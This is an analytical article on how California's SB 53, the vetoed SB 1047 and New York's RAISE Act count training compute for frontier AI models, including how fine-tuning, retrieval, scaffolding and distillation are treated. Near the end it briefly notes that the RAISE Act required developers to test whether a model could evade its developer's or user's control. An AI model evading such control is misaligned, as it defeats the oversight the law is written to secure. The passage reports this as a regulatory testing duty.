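# Training-compute definitions of frontier models in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

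## Training compute and what can change after training

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act are state laws on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A company that trains such a model must publish basic facts about it before release and report serious safety incidents to the state. If the company has large revenues, it must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

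Work on a model usually continues after its initial training. The company that built it may train it further, connect it to a search engine, or add software that lets it work for hours on its own, and other companies with access to the model may do much the same. Some of these changes make a system far more capable while adding almost nothing to the count of training operations. Whether they can bring a system under the two laws, and which company would then be responsible for it, depends on a few lines of statutory text. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had an express clause on derivatives of a covered model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act instead have a shorter sentence about later training.

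### Weights and operations

The models at issue are neural networks, most of them built to process language. Each consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for multiplying and adding them. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates which token should come next. During training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm measures each error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. The weights then stay fixed until someone trains the model again. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) similarly defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs".

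The number of operations follows from the number of weights. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a database of notable models, sets out the reasoning in *Estimation*, its guide to the figures. Passing one token through the model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, so two operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and that costs about twice as much again. Hence the two usual rules of thumb:

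- training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens
- inference compute (the operations spent when someone uses the model) ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

"Parameters" here means weights. Many large models route each token through only some of their weights, and the calculation includes only these "active" weights.

A model with a trillion active parameters would then reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens: 6 × (10^12 parameters) × (1.67 × 10^13 tokens) ≈ 10^26 operations. One can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time and peak speed, then discounting the result because large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 percent of the peak. A chip with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent of that, would need nearly 8,000 years to reach 10^26 operations, and about 29,000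 such chips would need 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that training the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind most current language models, took about 7 × 10^18 operations, so the legal threshold is some 14 million times higher.

Producing a single answer takes far less compute than training the model. The trillion-parameter model uses about 2 × 10^15 operations to process a thousand tokens, so it would have to process 50 billion such batches before its use took as much compute as its training.

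These formulas are approximations that leave open how to count some operations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* that companies count every operation alike whatever its numerical precision, and leave out calculations repeated only to save memory and experimental branches that the developer discarded. It would accept any shortcut that changes the total by less than 5 percent. Neither statute has counting rules this detailed. The difference seldom matters for a company with its own records unless a model is close to the threshold. Outsiders' estimates are less certain. Epoch AI attaches a margin of a factor of three either way even to the estimates it labels "confident", so a model that it put at 6 × 10^25 operations could fall on either side of the threshold.

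### Changes to the weights, and changes around them

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. A hospital company might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes. Fine-tuning changes the weights and takes six operations per parameter per token, as the original training did, but it often uses far less data. Fine-tuning the trillion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10^21 operations, or 0.006 percent of the threshold.

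Reinforcement learning also changes the weights. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem or a programming job, and a person or a program scores the attempt. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Because the model must generate attempts before it can learn from them, the process involves computation both to run the model and to update its weights.

Retrieval does not change the model's weights. Software searches a collection of documents, or the web, and adds what it finds to the model's input alongside the user's question. The model can then answer using documents written after its training ended. The trillion-parameter model uses about 2 × 10^16 operations of inference compute to process 10,000 retrieved tokens.

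Persistent memory works in a similar way but draws on the system's own past. The system stores notes, skills or records from one session and adds them to the input in a later one. An agent that has spent a week on a company's software may start the next week with a file of what it found, and it will seem to the user to have learned, even though its weights have not changed. The weights change only if a developer later fine-tunes the model on the stored records.

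Scaffolding, the broadest of these terms, covers the software around a model that gives it tools, plans, loops or other models to work with. In a simple coding scaffold, the model writes a program, the software runs it and returns the error messages, and the model tries again until the program works. More elaborate scaffolds divide a job among many copies of a model or among several different models. If a developer joins separately trained models and then trains the result together, Frontier Model Forum guidance treats them as one model and adds up all the compute. If the models only work side by side, as when a chat model passes its answers to a separate safety filter, the guidance treats them as separate models within one system, each with its own compute count. A system can therefore easily grow without any single model's count rising, though the guidance is an industry recommendation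 with no legal force.

### Where the figure came from, and why compute

The 10^26 threshold entered American policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order used it to determine which developers had to report to the federal government on their most powerful models. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), the order did not specify how to count fine-tuning toward the total. The European Union's AI Act, whose threshold is ten times lower, refers to the "cumulative" compute of training, and one of its recitals extends this to fine-tuning and synthetic data generation before release. The two state laws took their threshold from the executive order, but on this point they are closer to the EU act.

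Legislators could have based their definitions on something other than compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested in September 2024, the month of his veto, considered thresholds based on the developer (its headcount, for example), on cost, which compute measures, on the model's measured abilities, and on its impact once people use it. A large part of the case for compute is that a company can estimate it while drawing up the budget, whereas test results are available only once the model exists and the number of users becomes clear only after release. The California Legislature evidently valued this advance notice, since it told the state's Department of Technology to consider, when recommending any new definition, whether companies could tell before training or deployment that the law would apply to them.

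Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI argued in their *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (2025) on a draft of the California report that training compute is also a fair guide to what a model can do. They granted that more inference compute improves results, but said that at any fixed amount of it, the model with more training compute tends to perform better. They also thought the measure was hard to evade, except that derivative models can match a covered model's performance with quite different compute inputs. They saw little harm in letting one report cover several similar models when rules only require paperwork, but warned that rules meant to prevent particular harms might have to cover derivatives to be effective.

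A high threshold also exempts most of the industry, because few companies can run 29,000 advanced chips for 100 days. The California Legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to follow the frontier while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It added that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

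Compute alone is not a good measure of danger, and Bommasani and colleagues advised against using it that way. They noted that gains in algorithmic efficiency keep lowering the compute a given ability requires, that developers were shifting effort from training to inference, and that compute does not measure how widely people use a model. They preferred to use it as an easy first filter to find the developers who deserve a closer look. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a doubling time of about six months for the training compute of frontier systems. At that pace, frontier training compute grows 64-fold in three years, leaving a fixed threshold well below it. A fixed threshold can therefore come to include models that are no longer exceptional while missing capable ones that needed less training.

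One advantage of measuring compute, according to Bommasani and colleagues, is that data centre operators may be able to verify the figures. But *FLOP around and find out* observes that, in practice, the European and Californian thresholds still depend entirely on what developers report about themselves.

### The two laws and their two tiers

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The operative New York text is an amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), whose definitions match California's almost word for word. Both laws define a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations, including any later training. A frontier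 developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model with that much compute. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model and must report critical safety incidents, in California to the Office of Emergency Services and in New York to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments. The Attorney General of each state can sue for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, rising to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Both penalty clauses cover only large frontier developers, so a smaller company above the compute threshold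 has duties under these provisions but faces no fine under them. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act on November 17, and that the new Financial Services office has opened registration for large developers.

### Four cases

How these definitions treat a later change to a model depends on who makes it and whether it changes the weights. Bommasani and colleagues raised the first point in a footnote, remarking that policymakers may want different obligations for a model's original developer and for a downstream company that modifies it. For example, a developer might train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold.

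| | The original developer makes the change | Another party makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| **The weights change** | The developer adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. Does the model become a frontier model? | A second company obtains the weights and performs the same 2 × 10^25 operations. Must it add the first company's 9 × 10^25 to its own? |
| **Only the surrounding software changes** | The developer adds retrieval, persistent memory and tools. The system can do more, but does any of this count toward 10^26? | A second company builds an agent on the model over the internet and never holds the weights. Has it trained anything at all? |

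When the original model already exceeds the compute threshold, its status as a frontier model is settled, but it is uncertain whether a later change requires a new report and who would have to produce it.

Knowledge distillation does not fit neatly into any of the cells, because it produces a second set of weights and leaves the first unchanged. A developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. At that ratio, a student of a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would need only 6 × 10^24, far below the threshold. The ratio may not hold for today's much larger models, but Epoch AI notes that compute-based policies typically count only the student's training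 run.

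## 2024: SB 1047 and its clause on derivatives of a covered model

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, dealt with later changes to a model in much more detail than SB 53 or the RAISE Act. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on February 7, 2024, and both houses passed it at the end of August, a month before Newsom's veto. The bill addressed "critical harms", meaning mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model's actions that would be serious crimes if a person did them. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. Someone might cause such a harm with an altered copy of a model that was safe when its developer released it, and the bill's term for such a copy was "covered model derivative".

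### Covered models and their derivatives

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined two kinds of covered model. The first was a model trained using more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The second was a model made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning was the developer of the new covered model. From 2027 a state agency could reset both compute thresholds every year, but the dollar amounts could change only with inflation.

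The cost conditions mattered because the price of compute falls. On a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. A model trained with that much compute would be covered at $2 an hour, because training would cost $139 million, but not at $1 an hour, because it would cost $69 million.

A covered model derivative was any of the following:

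- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning"
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million
- a copy combined with other software

The Legislature defined "post-training modification" as modifying a model's capabilities "by any means". Its examples were fine-tuning, providing "access to tools or data", removing safeguards against misuse, and combining the model with other software. Retrieval and persistent memory give a model access to data, and scaffolding gives it tools and combines it with other software. A covered model with any of these additions was therefore a derivative, however little compute the addition took.

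The entry for copies combined with other software did not require a change in what the model could do. Read literally, it applied to a covered model behind an ordinary chat page. It also applied regardless of who held the copy. A company whose agent calls the model over the internet never has the weights, but it has arguably combined the copy on the original developer's servers with its own software.

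The definition did not cover knowledge distillation, because every entry on the list starts from a copy of a covered model and a student model has its own weights. The student would have been a covered model only if its own training passed the compute and cost tests.

### From "hazardous capability" to derivatives

In the spring of 2024 the bill dealt with later modification elsewhere, in its definition of a dangerous model. The March 20 version, which the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed, relied on the term "hazardous capability". A model had such a capability if people could use it to cause one of the listed harms in a way that would be significantly harder without it. The capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model. A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by making a "positive safety determination",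 which meant reasonably excluding any such capability while allowing a margin for safety and for later modifications.

That version also covered models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations if the developer had used enough compute that they could be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks to a model trained with 10^26. A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody could tell what this meant in practice, and the committee agreed that the definition lacked clarity. The June 5 amendments removed the benchmark test.

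Other changes concerned how much someone had to fine-tune another developer's model before it counted as their own. At first no amount was enough, because the definition of a derivative excluded only models trained entirely independently. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, dated May 20, Wiener (2024) said he was considering changes to the definition. The June 5 version also excluded models fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the compute used to train the original. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed this amendment under the heading "The Big Fix" in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*.

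A company that fine-tunes another's model can apply a percentage threshold only if it knows how much compute the original developer used. The June 5 version therefore required developers who let others fine-tune their models to give them enough information to determine whether the fine-tuning had reached 25 percent.

Two weeks later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed replacing the percentage with a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 operations, and struck out the duty to supply this information. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the change slightly raised the amount of fine-tuning required before the result ceased to be a derivative, from 25 percent of the original training compute to 30 percent. For a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, it cut that amount from 10^26 operations to 3 × 10^25.

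The committee also closed what it called a loophole. The June 5 version exempted derivatives from most of the requirements but did not require that someone other than the original developer own or operate them. A company could therefore train a dangerous model, copy it unchanged to other machines, and claim the exemption for the copy. The committee's amendments made the developer responsible for both the covered model and its derivatives. They also removed the term "hazardous capability", including the clause on modification by outside experts, and abolished the exemption for developers who certified that their models had no such capability. Every developer of a covered model would instead have to test for the risks of post-training modifications. The definition of a developer had included anyone who created, owned or otherwise had responsibility for a model, with an express exception for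 application developers using other companies' models. It now depended on who trained the model, so application developers no longer needed an exception.

The committee doubted that the fine-tuning figure was workable. It pointed out that the original developer would be responsible for a model's safety until someone else had added nearly a third of the original training compute, and commented, "It is not clear that this is possible." Leaked specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. According to OpenAI's guidance, fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one token for every 65 million in the original training. The committee left the figure unchanged but empowered a state body to revise it from 2027, when there might be better evidence on how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe.

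In July an intermediate version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), added an exclusion for some harms involving other software. The last substantial changes came in August, and Nathan Calvin explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors. Under these amendments, anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would not be a developer, and no agency could alter that amount.

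Calvin also said that when several parties fine-tune the same model in turn, each would have duties only after doing the entire threshold amount itself, because an open model may have gone through an unknown amount of fine-tuning before someone downloads it. For example, if three unrelated companies each added 2 × 10^25 operations to a covered model, one after another, the additions would total 6 × 10^25, twice the threshold, but none of the three would become a developer. Calvin expected the common law to deal with people who deliberately split up a run to stay below the threshold.

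### The $10 million condition and cheap fine-tuning

The August amendments placed the cost condition in the definitions of both a covered model and a derivative, but it had a different effect in the second. Under the July text, any copy fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations was a derivative. The final text also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million.

| Fine-tuning of a covered model | Cost above $10 million | Cost of $10 million or less |
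|---|---|---|
| **3 × 10^25 operations or more** | A new covered model, with the fine-tuner as its developer | Not a new covered model, and not a derivative by reason of the fine-tuning |
| **Less than 3 × 10^25 operations** | A derivative of the original covered model | Not a derivative by reason of the fine-tuning |

At $2 per chip-hour, $10 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations on the same chip. Only fine-tuning that used between that amount and 3 × 10^25 operations would have produced a derivative under this part of the definition. A hospital company that fine-tuned a covered model with a trillion active parameters on a billion tokens of clinical notes would spend about $8,000. Most fine-tuning costs closer to that than to $10 million, so a strict reading of the definition excludes nearly all of it.

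This was probably a drafting mistake. Calvin presented the $10 million condition as protection for people who fine-tune models, and gave no sign that the sponsors meant to free the original developer from responsibility for cheap modifications. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the August text, describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. To cover everything short of a new covered model, the definition should have included fine-tuning that fell below either the compute threshold or the cost threshold. The final text instead required fine-tuning to fall below the compute threshold and above the cost threshold.

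Other parts of the bill would have filled some of the gap. The hospital would presumably run its fine-tuned model inside its records system, and a copy combined with other software counted as a derivative whatever the fine-tuning cost. A developer could answer that this reading makes the cost condition almost meaningless, which courts generally try to avoid. The testing duties are a firmer basis, because they required the developer to assess the risks of post-training modifications, including fine-tuning of any size. A critical harm could also be one that the covered model had "materially enabled", so the state could have argued that the original model enabled what a cheaply altered copy did.

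### Who owed the duties

Nearly all the bill's duties fell on the developer, meaning whoever trained a covered model from the start or did enough fine-tuning to create a new one. Before training, the developer had to adopt a safety and security protocol with a procedure for testing whether the model and its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol had to describe in detail how the tests addressed post-training modifications and the possibility that people would use the model to make such modifications or to create another covered model. Before release, the developer had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place against critical harm from the model and its derivatives. By then it also had to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace a derivative's actions to that derivative. The developer could not release a model or derivative that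 posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Some duties applied only to derivatives that the developer controlled. The developer had to protect these against theft and unsafe modification, be able to shut them down, and report safety incidents involving them within 72 hours. An agent running on the developer's own servers was probably under its control, even if another company had written the agent's software. Downloaded copies were outside its control, so the developer of an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) had no duty to shut down or monitor copies held by others. It still had to consider, before release, what other people might turn those copies into.

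A developer that added retrieval or tools to its own covered model after release could have relied on the original model's statement of compliance instead of filing a new one. The additions would have come up in the yearly review of the protocol, which had to account for changes in the model's capabilities, and in the yearly independent audit.

A company that only built scaffolding around somebody else's covered model was not a developer. Its product was a derivative, but the duties fell on the original developer. The *Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that the only other parties with obligations were operators of large computing clusters, who had to check the identity of customers buying enough compute to train a covered model, and contractors, who could not retaliate against whistleblowers. Wiener had likewise told the Senate Judiciary Committee that all application developers would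 have "zero new duties".

The derivatives clause did not cover systems built on a model below the threshold. If a developer trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, the model was not covered, so nothing built on it counted as a derivative, whatever tools, data or memory anyone added later. A second company could train the same model for another 5 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 1.4 × 10^26, and still not be a developer, because fine-tuning could make a company a developer only if the original model was already covered, and the second company's own compute was well below 10^26.

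The result is less certain if the original developer does the additional training. The final text counted the compute "used" in training a model without specifying whether a later run counted toward the total, and its definition of fine-tuning applied only to covered models and their derivatives. The natural reading is that a developer's second run was more training of the same model, and that the model became covered once the total passed 10^26 operations and met the cost threshold.

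### The dispute over other people's modifications

Opponents had complained about the treatment of derivatives from the beginning. In April, the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that developers would have to guard against harms caused by their models and by third parties using them. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm, because the developer could not foresee or block every use. In July, Fortune (2024) described developers as afraid of legal liability for how customers deployed or modified their models.

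The objection was most serious for open-weight models, because a developer that has published its weights cannot watch for misuse or cut off a user, as a developer selling access over the internet can. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that develop or distribute open software and models, wrote to Wiener on August 8 that developers could not responsibly certify outcomes that depended on other people. They compared a model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They were particularly concerned about having to identify tests that would give "reasonable assurance" of the safety of derivatives, and wanted lawmakers to divide responsibility according to what each party could technically do.

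Academics feared that the bill would hurt their own work. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) objected in a Fortune commentary that it made the original developer liable for misuse along with the person responsible, and that no developer could predict every use of a model. University researchers depend on models whose weights they can download and study, so a rule that made companies cautious about releasing such models would hurt researchers even though they had no duties under it. Representative Zoe Lofgren, quoted in Reason, predicted that developers would stop releasing open-source models.

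Wiener's replies stressed how few people the bill would regulate. In his open letter he wrote that nobody "tinkering with open model weights at home" would have to do anything, because the requirements applied only to whoever had trained the original model. That was accurate, but it did not address Lofgren's concern, which was how the original developer would behave and how that would affect everyone who relied on its models. A better answer was that the bill covered very few models. In June the Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of the threshold compute, so the bill would initially have affected no existing open model.

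Some of the criticism misread the text. Li wrote that a mandatory "kill switch" would make programmers afraid to build on models that someone might delete. Wiener, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), told Lofgren that the shutdown duty applied only while a model was in its developer's possession. The July wording was a little loose on this, because it limited the duty to derivatives under the developer's control but set no such limit for covered models. The August amendments added one. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*, also disputed Li's account of developers' liability and complained that she offered too little as an alternative.

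The August amendments addressed the critics' objections better than these replies did. They replaced the earlier requirement of "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. Developers no longer had to specify before training which test results would prove a derivative safe. The state could seek civil penalties from a developer only for a violation that caused actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that had tested sensibly for dangerous modifications and acted on the results would have had a good defence even if somebody later found one it had missed.

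The amendments also narrowed the harms that counted. Since July the bill had excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to that software's ability to cause the harm. Suppose a criminal gang has a program that can already disable a power grid, and connects it to a covered model that only translates messages. The combination is a derivative, but the damage is not a critical harm. If the model finds the weaknesses that the program exploits, the exclusion does not apply. The exclusion would therefore seldom have helped the developer of a model that powers an agent, because most of the agent's abilities come from the model.

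In August the Legislature added a more general exclusion for harms that the developer did not cause or materially enable by creating, storing, using or releasing the model or a derivative. Calvin gave the example of a malicious actor who makes a safe model highly dangerous but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch. The original developer would not be liable, because access to its model had made no difference. The same reasoning answers the word-processor comparison, since anyone can write a ransom note by hand.

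The *Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would ask whether the malicious actor could have caused the harm anyway. A developer might then have argued that a rival's covered model would have served the attacker just as well, a defence that would have become easier to make as more such models appeared. The Legislature ruled out a similar argument about dangerous information by excluding harm from a model's output only if an ordinary person could reasonably obtain the information from a source other than a covered model or derivative. The general exclusion had no such limit, so it was unclear whether a developer could use a competitor's equally capable model as a defence.

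## From the 2024 veto to March 2026: how California and New York arrived at the same definition

### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), addressed to the State Senate, he objected to the bill's basic approach of using training cost and the number of operations to decide which models the state would regulate. The alternative, he wrote, was to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He did not mention derivatives or open-weight models, which had taken up much of that summer's debate.

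Newsom objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous or more so. SB 1047 did exclude nearly all small models, including distilled ones.

Newsom also thought the test covered too much. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. This objection is harder to act on because a general-purpose model has no single setting, and its developer cannot know during training where customers will use it or what software they will attach to it. A rule based on use would have to apply mainly to those customers, whom SB 1047 had deliberately left alone.

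The governor agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress, but he wanted any law to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He asked three academics to help: Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their working group released a draft report in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June.

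### The California report's advice

Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote the report for the group, took no position on any bill, but they advised that training compute "should not be used alone". If legislators used it at all, they thought it would probably work best as the first filter described earlier. They cited the growth of inference compute and gains in efficiency, and pointed out that models for text, images and other media need very different amounts of compute, so one figure cannot suit them all. They also warned that distillation and synthetic data complicate the accounting. For instance, it is not obvious how much of the compute used to train and run the teacher model should count toward the student's total.

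The working group received more than 60 responses to its draft. Everyone who commented on compute thresholds acknowledged that they had serious flaws, but some called them useful and necessary, while others wanted the group to dismiss them more firmly. In the final version, Bommasani and colleagues strengthened their criticism of relying on compute alone and added the passages on distillation, efficiency and derivative models. They did not propose a rule for derivative models, writing only in a footnote that addressing them was essential if obligations were to be proportionate.

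They were also wary of general tests of a company's size. DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, had built a highly influential model, and even OpenAI and Anthropic had few employees compared with large businesses. A headcount test might miss such companies but include a huge manufacturer that was only experimenting with AI. They thought tests based on a model's measured risks or its effects on the public better fitted the purpose of safety law, but nobody had settled which risk evaluations to trust, and the developer of an open-weight model may not know who uses it.

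Bommasani and colleagues gave the EU's AI Act as an example of a more flexible design. Its compute threshold is only the default test, and the regulator may also consider a model's benchmark results or its number of users. A scientific panel can alert the regulator to a risky model that the numerical tests miss. Whatever test a legislature chose, they wanted a way to replace the metric as well as change the number. They also warned, based on New York's experience with an earlier AI law, that if companies alone decide whether a law applies to them, many may conclude that it does not.

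### SB 53 between July and September 2025

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began with a compute test for companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a July 16 hearing, describes a draft that regulated "large developers", defined as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A large developer's duties extended to its other foundation models, however little compute was used to train them. It had to publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified foundation model. It could leave a model out of its safety protocol, but had to explain how it decided that such models posed no material catastrophic risk.

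This arrangement would have covered many later changes without any rule on derivatives. Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 operations and distils it into a student model with 6 × 10^24. Under the July draft, the teacher would have made the company a large developer, so it would have had to publish a transparency report for the student too. It would also have had to publish one for a separate model that it had trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and later equipped with tools. A different company that distilled the same teacher would have had no duties unless it had trained a model above the threshold itself.

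The July draft also allowed the Attorney General to change the definition of a large developer by regulation each year from 2027. The committee explained that the new definition could rely on a model's capabilities or a developer's financial resources instead of compute alone. An Attorney General who decided that distillation or heavier use of compute at inference had made 10^26 a poor test could have replaced it without a new statute. The new definition still had to cover only well-resourced developers at the frontier. If poorer developers, or those well behind the frontier, came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General could only send the Legislature a report and a proposal.

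At the July hearing the committee added a revenue test of $100 million to the definition, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Much larger changes followed on September 5. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which heard the bill again on September 11, listed them in a second analysis and gave one reason for all of them: "to address opposition concerns". Several concerned scope:

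- The bill now covered only frontier models, and dropped foundation models below the compute threshold.
- The Attorney General lost the power to change the definition. The Department of Technology would instead make yearly recommendations, which have no effect unless the Legislature acts on them.
- The revenue test rose from $100 million to $500 million.

The Legislature also removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

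In the distillation example, the company now had to produce a report for the teacher but not for the student. One clause still reflects the earlier scope by encouraging, but not requiring, frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their smaller foundation models.

The September text was broader in one respect. The July version, as the committee amended it, would not have covered a company that had passed 10^26 operations but had less than $100 million in revenue. The September text made such a company a frontier developer, with the lighter of the two sets of duties. Once a company passed the compute threshold, its revenue determined only which duties applied. Bommasani and colleagues had also suggested compute as a first filter, but they had in mind a closer look at the models and their effects as the next step, whereas SB 53's second test considers only the company's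 revenue.

Three trade groups (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) quoted the report to argue against the revenue test. They said a small company could build a dangerous model, and mentioned DeepSeek. They also wrote that downstream developers routinely fine-tune models "in ways that could potentially increase risk", and asked that the bill state that a frontier developer's obligations do not extend to a model that an unaffiliated party has substantially modified. The Legislature passed SB 53 without that statement. It also did not include SB 1047's requirement that the original developer consider what others might do with its model.

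The bill did gain a sentence that adds the compute the developer uses for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" to that of the original training run. The committee's September analysis left this sentence out of its summary of the frontier model definition, so the analysis does not help explain the wording. The next two sections examine how to read it.

Newsom signed SB 53 in late September 2025, a year after the veto. The law had no training-cost test, but it still used the number of training operations, which he had also criticised.

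### The first RAISE Act

Meanwhile, in June 2025, both houses of New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) also used the term "frontier model" but defined it differently. A model qualified if its developer had trained it with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, much as in SB 1047. It did not have to be a foundation model, so a system trained only on biological data could have qualified.

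A model also counted as a frontier model if someone made it by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model of the first kind and the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. The act defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities.

On a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the teacher in the earlier example would have cost about $278 million to train and the student about $8.3 million. Both would have been frontier models, even though the student used only 6 percent of the threshold compute. But at $1 an hour, the student would have cost about $4.2 million and fallen outside the act, while the teacher would still have been covered.

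The wording left other gaps. A student as large as its teacher was not "smaller", and a developer could dispute whether a student that had lost some of its teacher's abilities was "similar". Reinforcement learning guided by a larger model might not count as supervised learning. The rule also did not cover a model distilled from the student, because the student was a frontier model only by virtue of distillation.

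Distilling a frontier model also did not always bring duties. These fell on "large developers", meaning those that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A company whose only frontier model was an $8.3 million student was not a large developer, although the student legally counted as a frontier model. The company could have become a large developer by making many such models, since 17 students at $6 million each would cost $102 million. In practice, the rule would mostly have applied to companies distilling their own large models, not to outside companies that spent modestly.

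For changes other than distillation, the act relied on testing. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to adopt a safety and security protocol detailing its testing procedure. The tests had to address whether anyone could misuse the model, modify it, run it with "increased computational resources", combine it with other software, or use it to create another frontier model, in a way that would increase the risk of critical harm. They also had to address whether the model could evade its developer's or user's control. An earlier New York State Senate version already listed modification and combination with other software, but increased computational resources were added later.

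Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from a model committing serious crimes without meaningful human intervention. A model might, for example, fail to break into a power company's network in one attempt but succeed with a scanning tool and a thousand attempts. Neither the tool nor the extra attempts would add to its training compute, but the developer's protocol had to describe how it tested for this possibility. The act forbade a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer also had to review its protocol every year to account for changes in the model's capabilities.

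The act attributed harm inflicted by another person to the developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and better design or safeguards could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. This was a more precise response than SB 1047's to the complaint that a developer cannot control every user.

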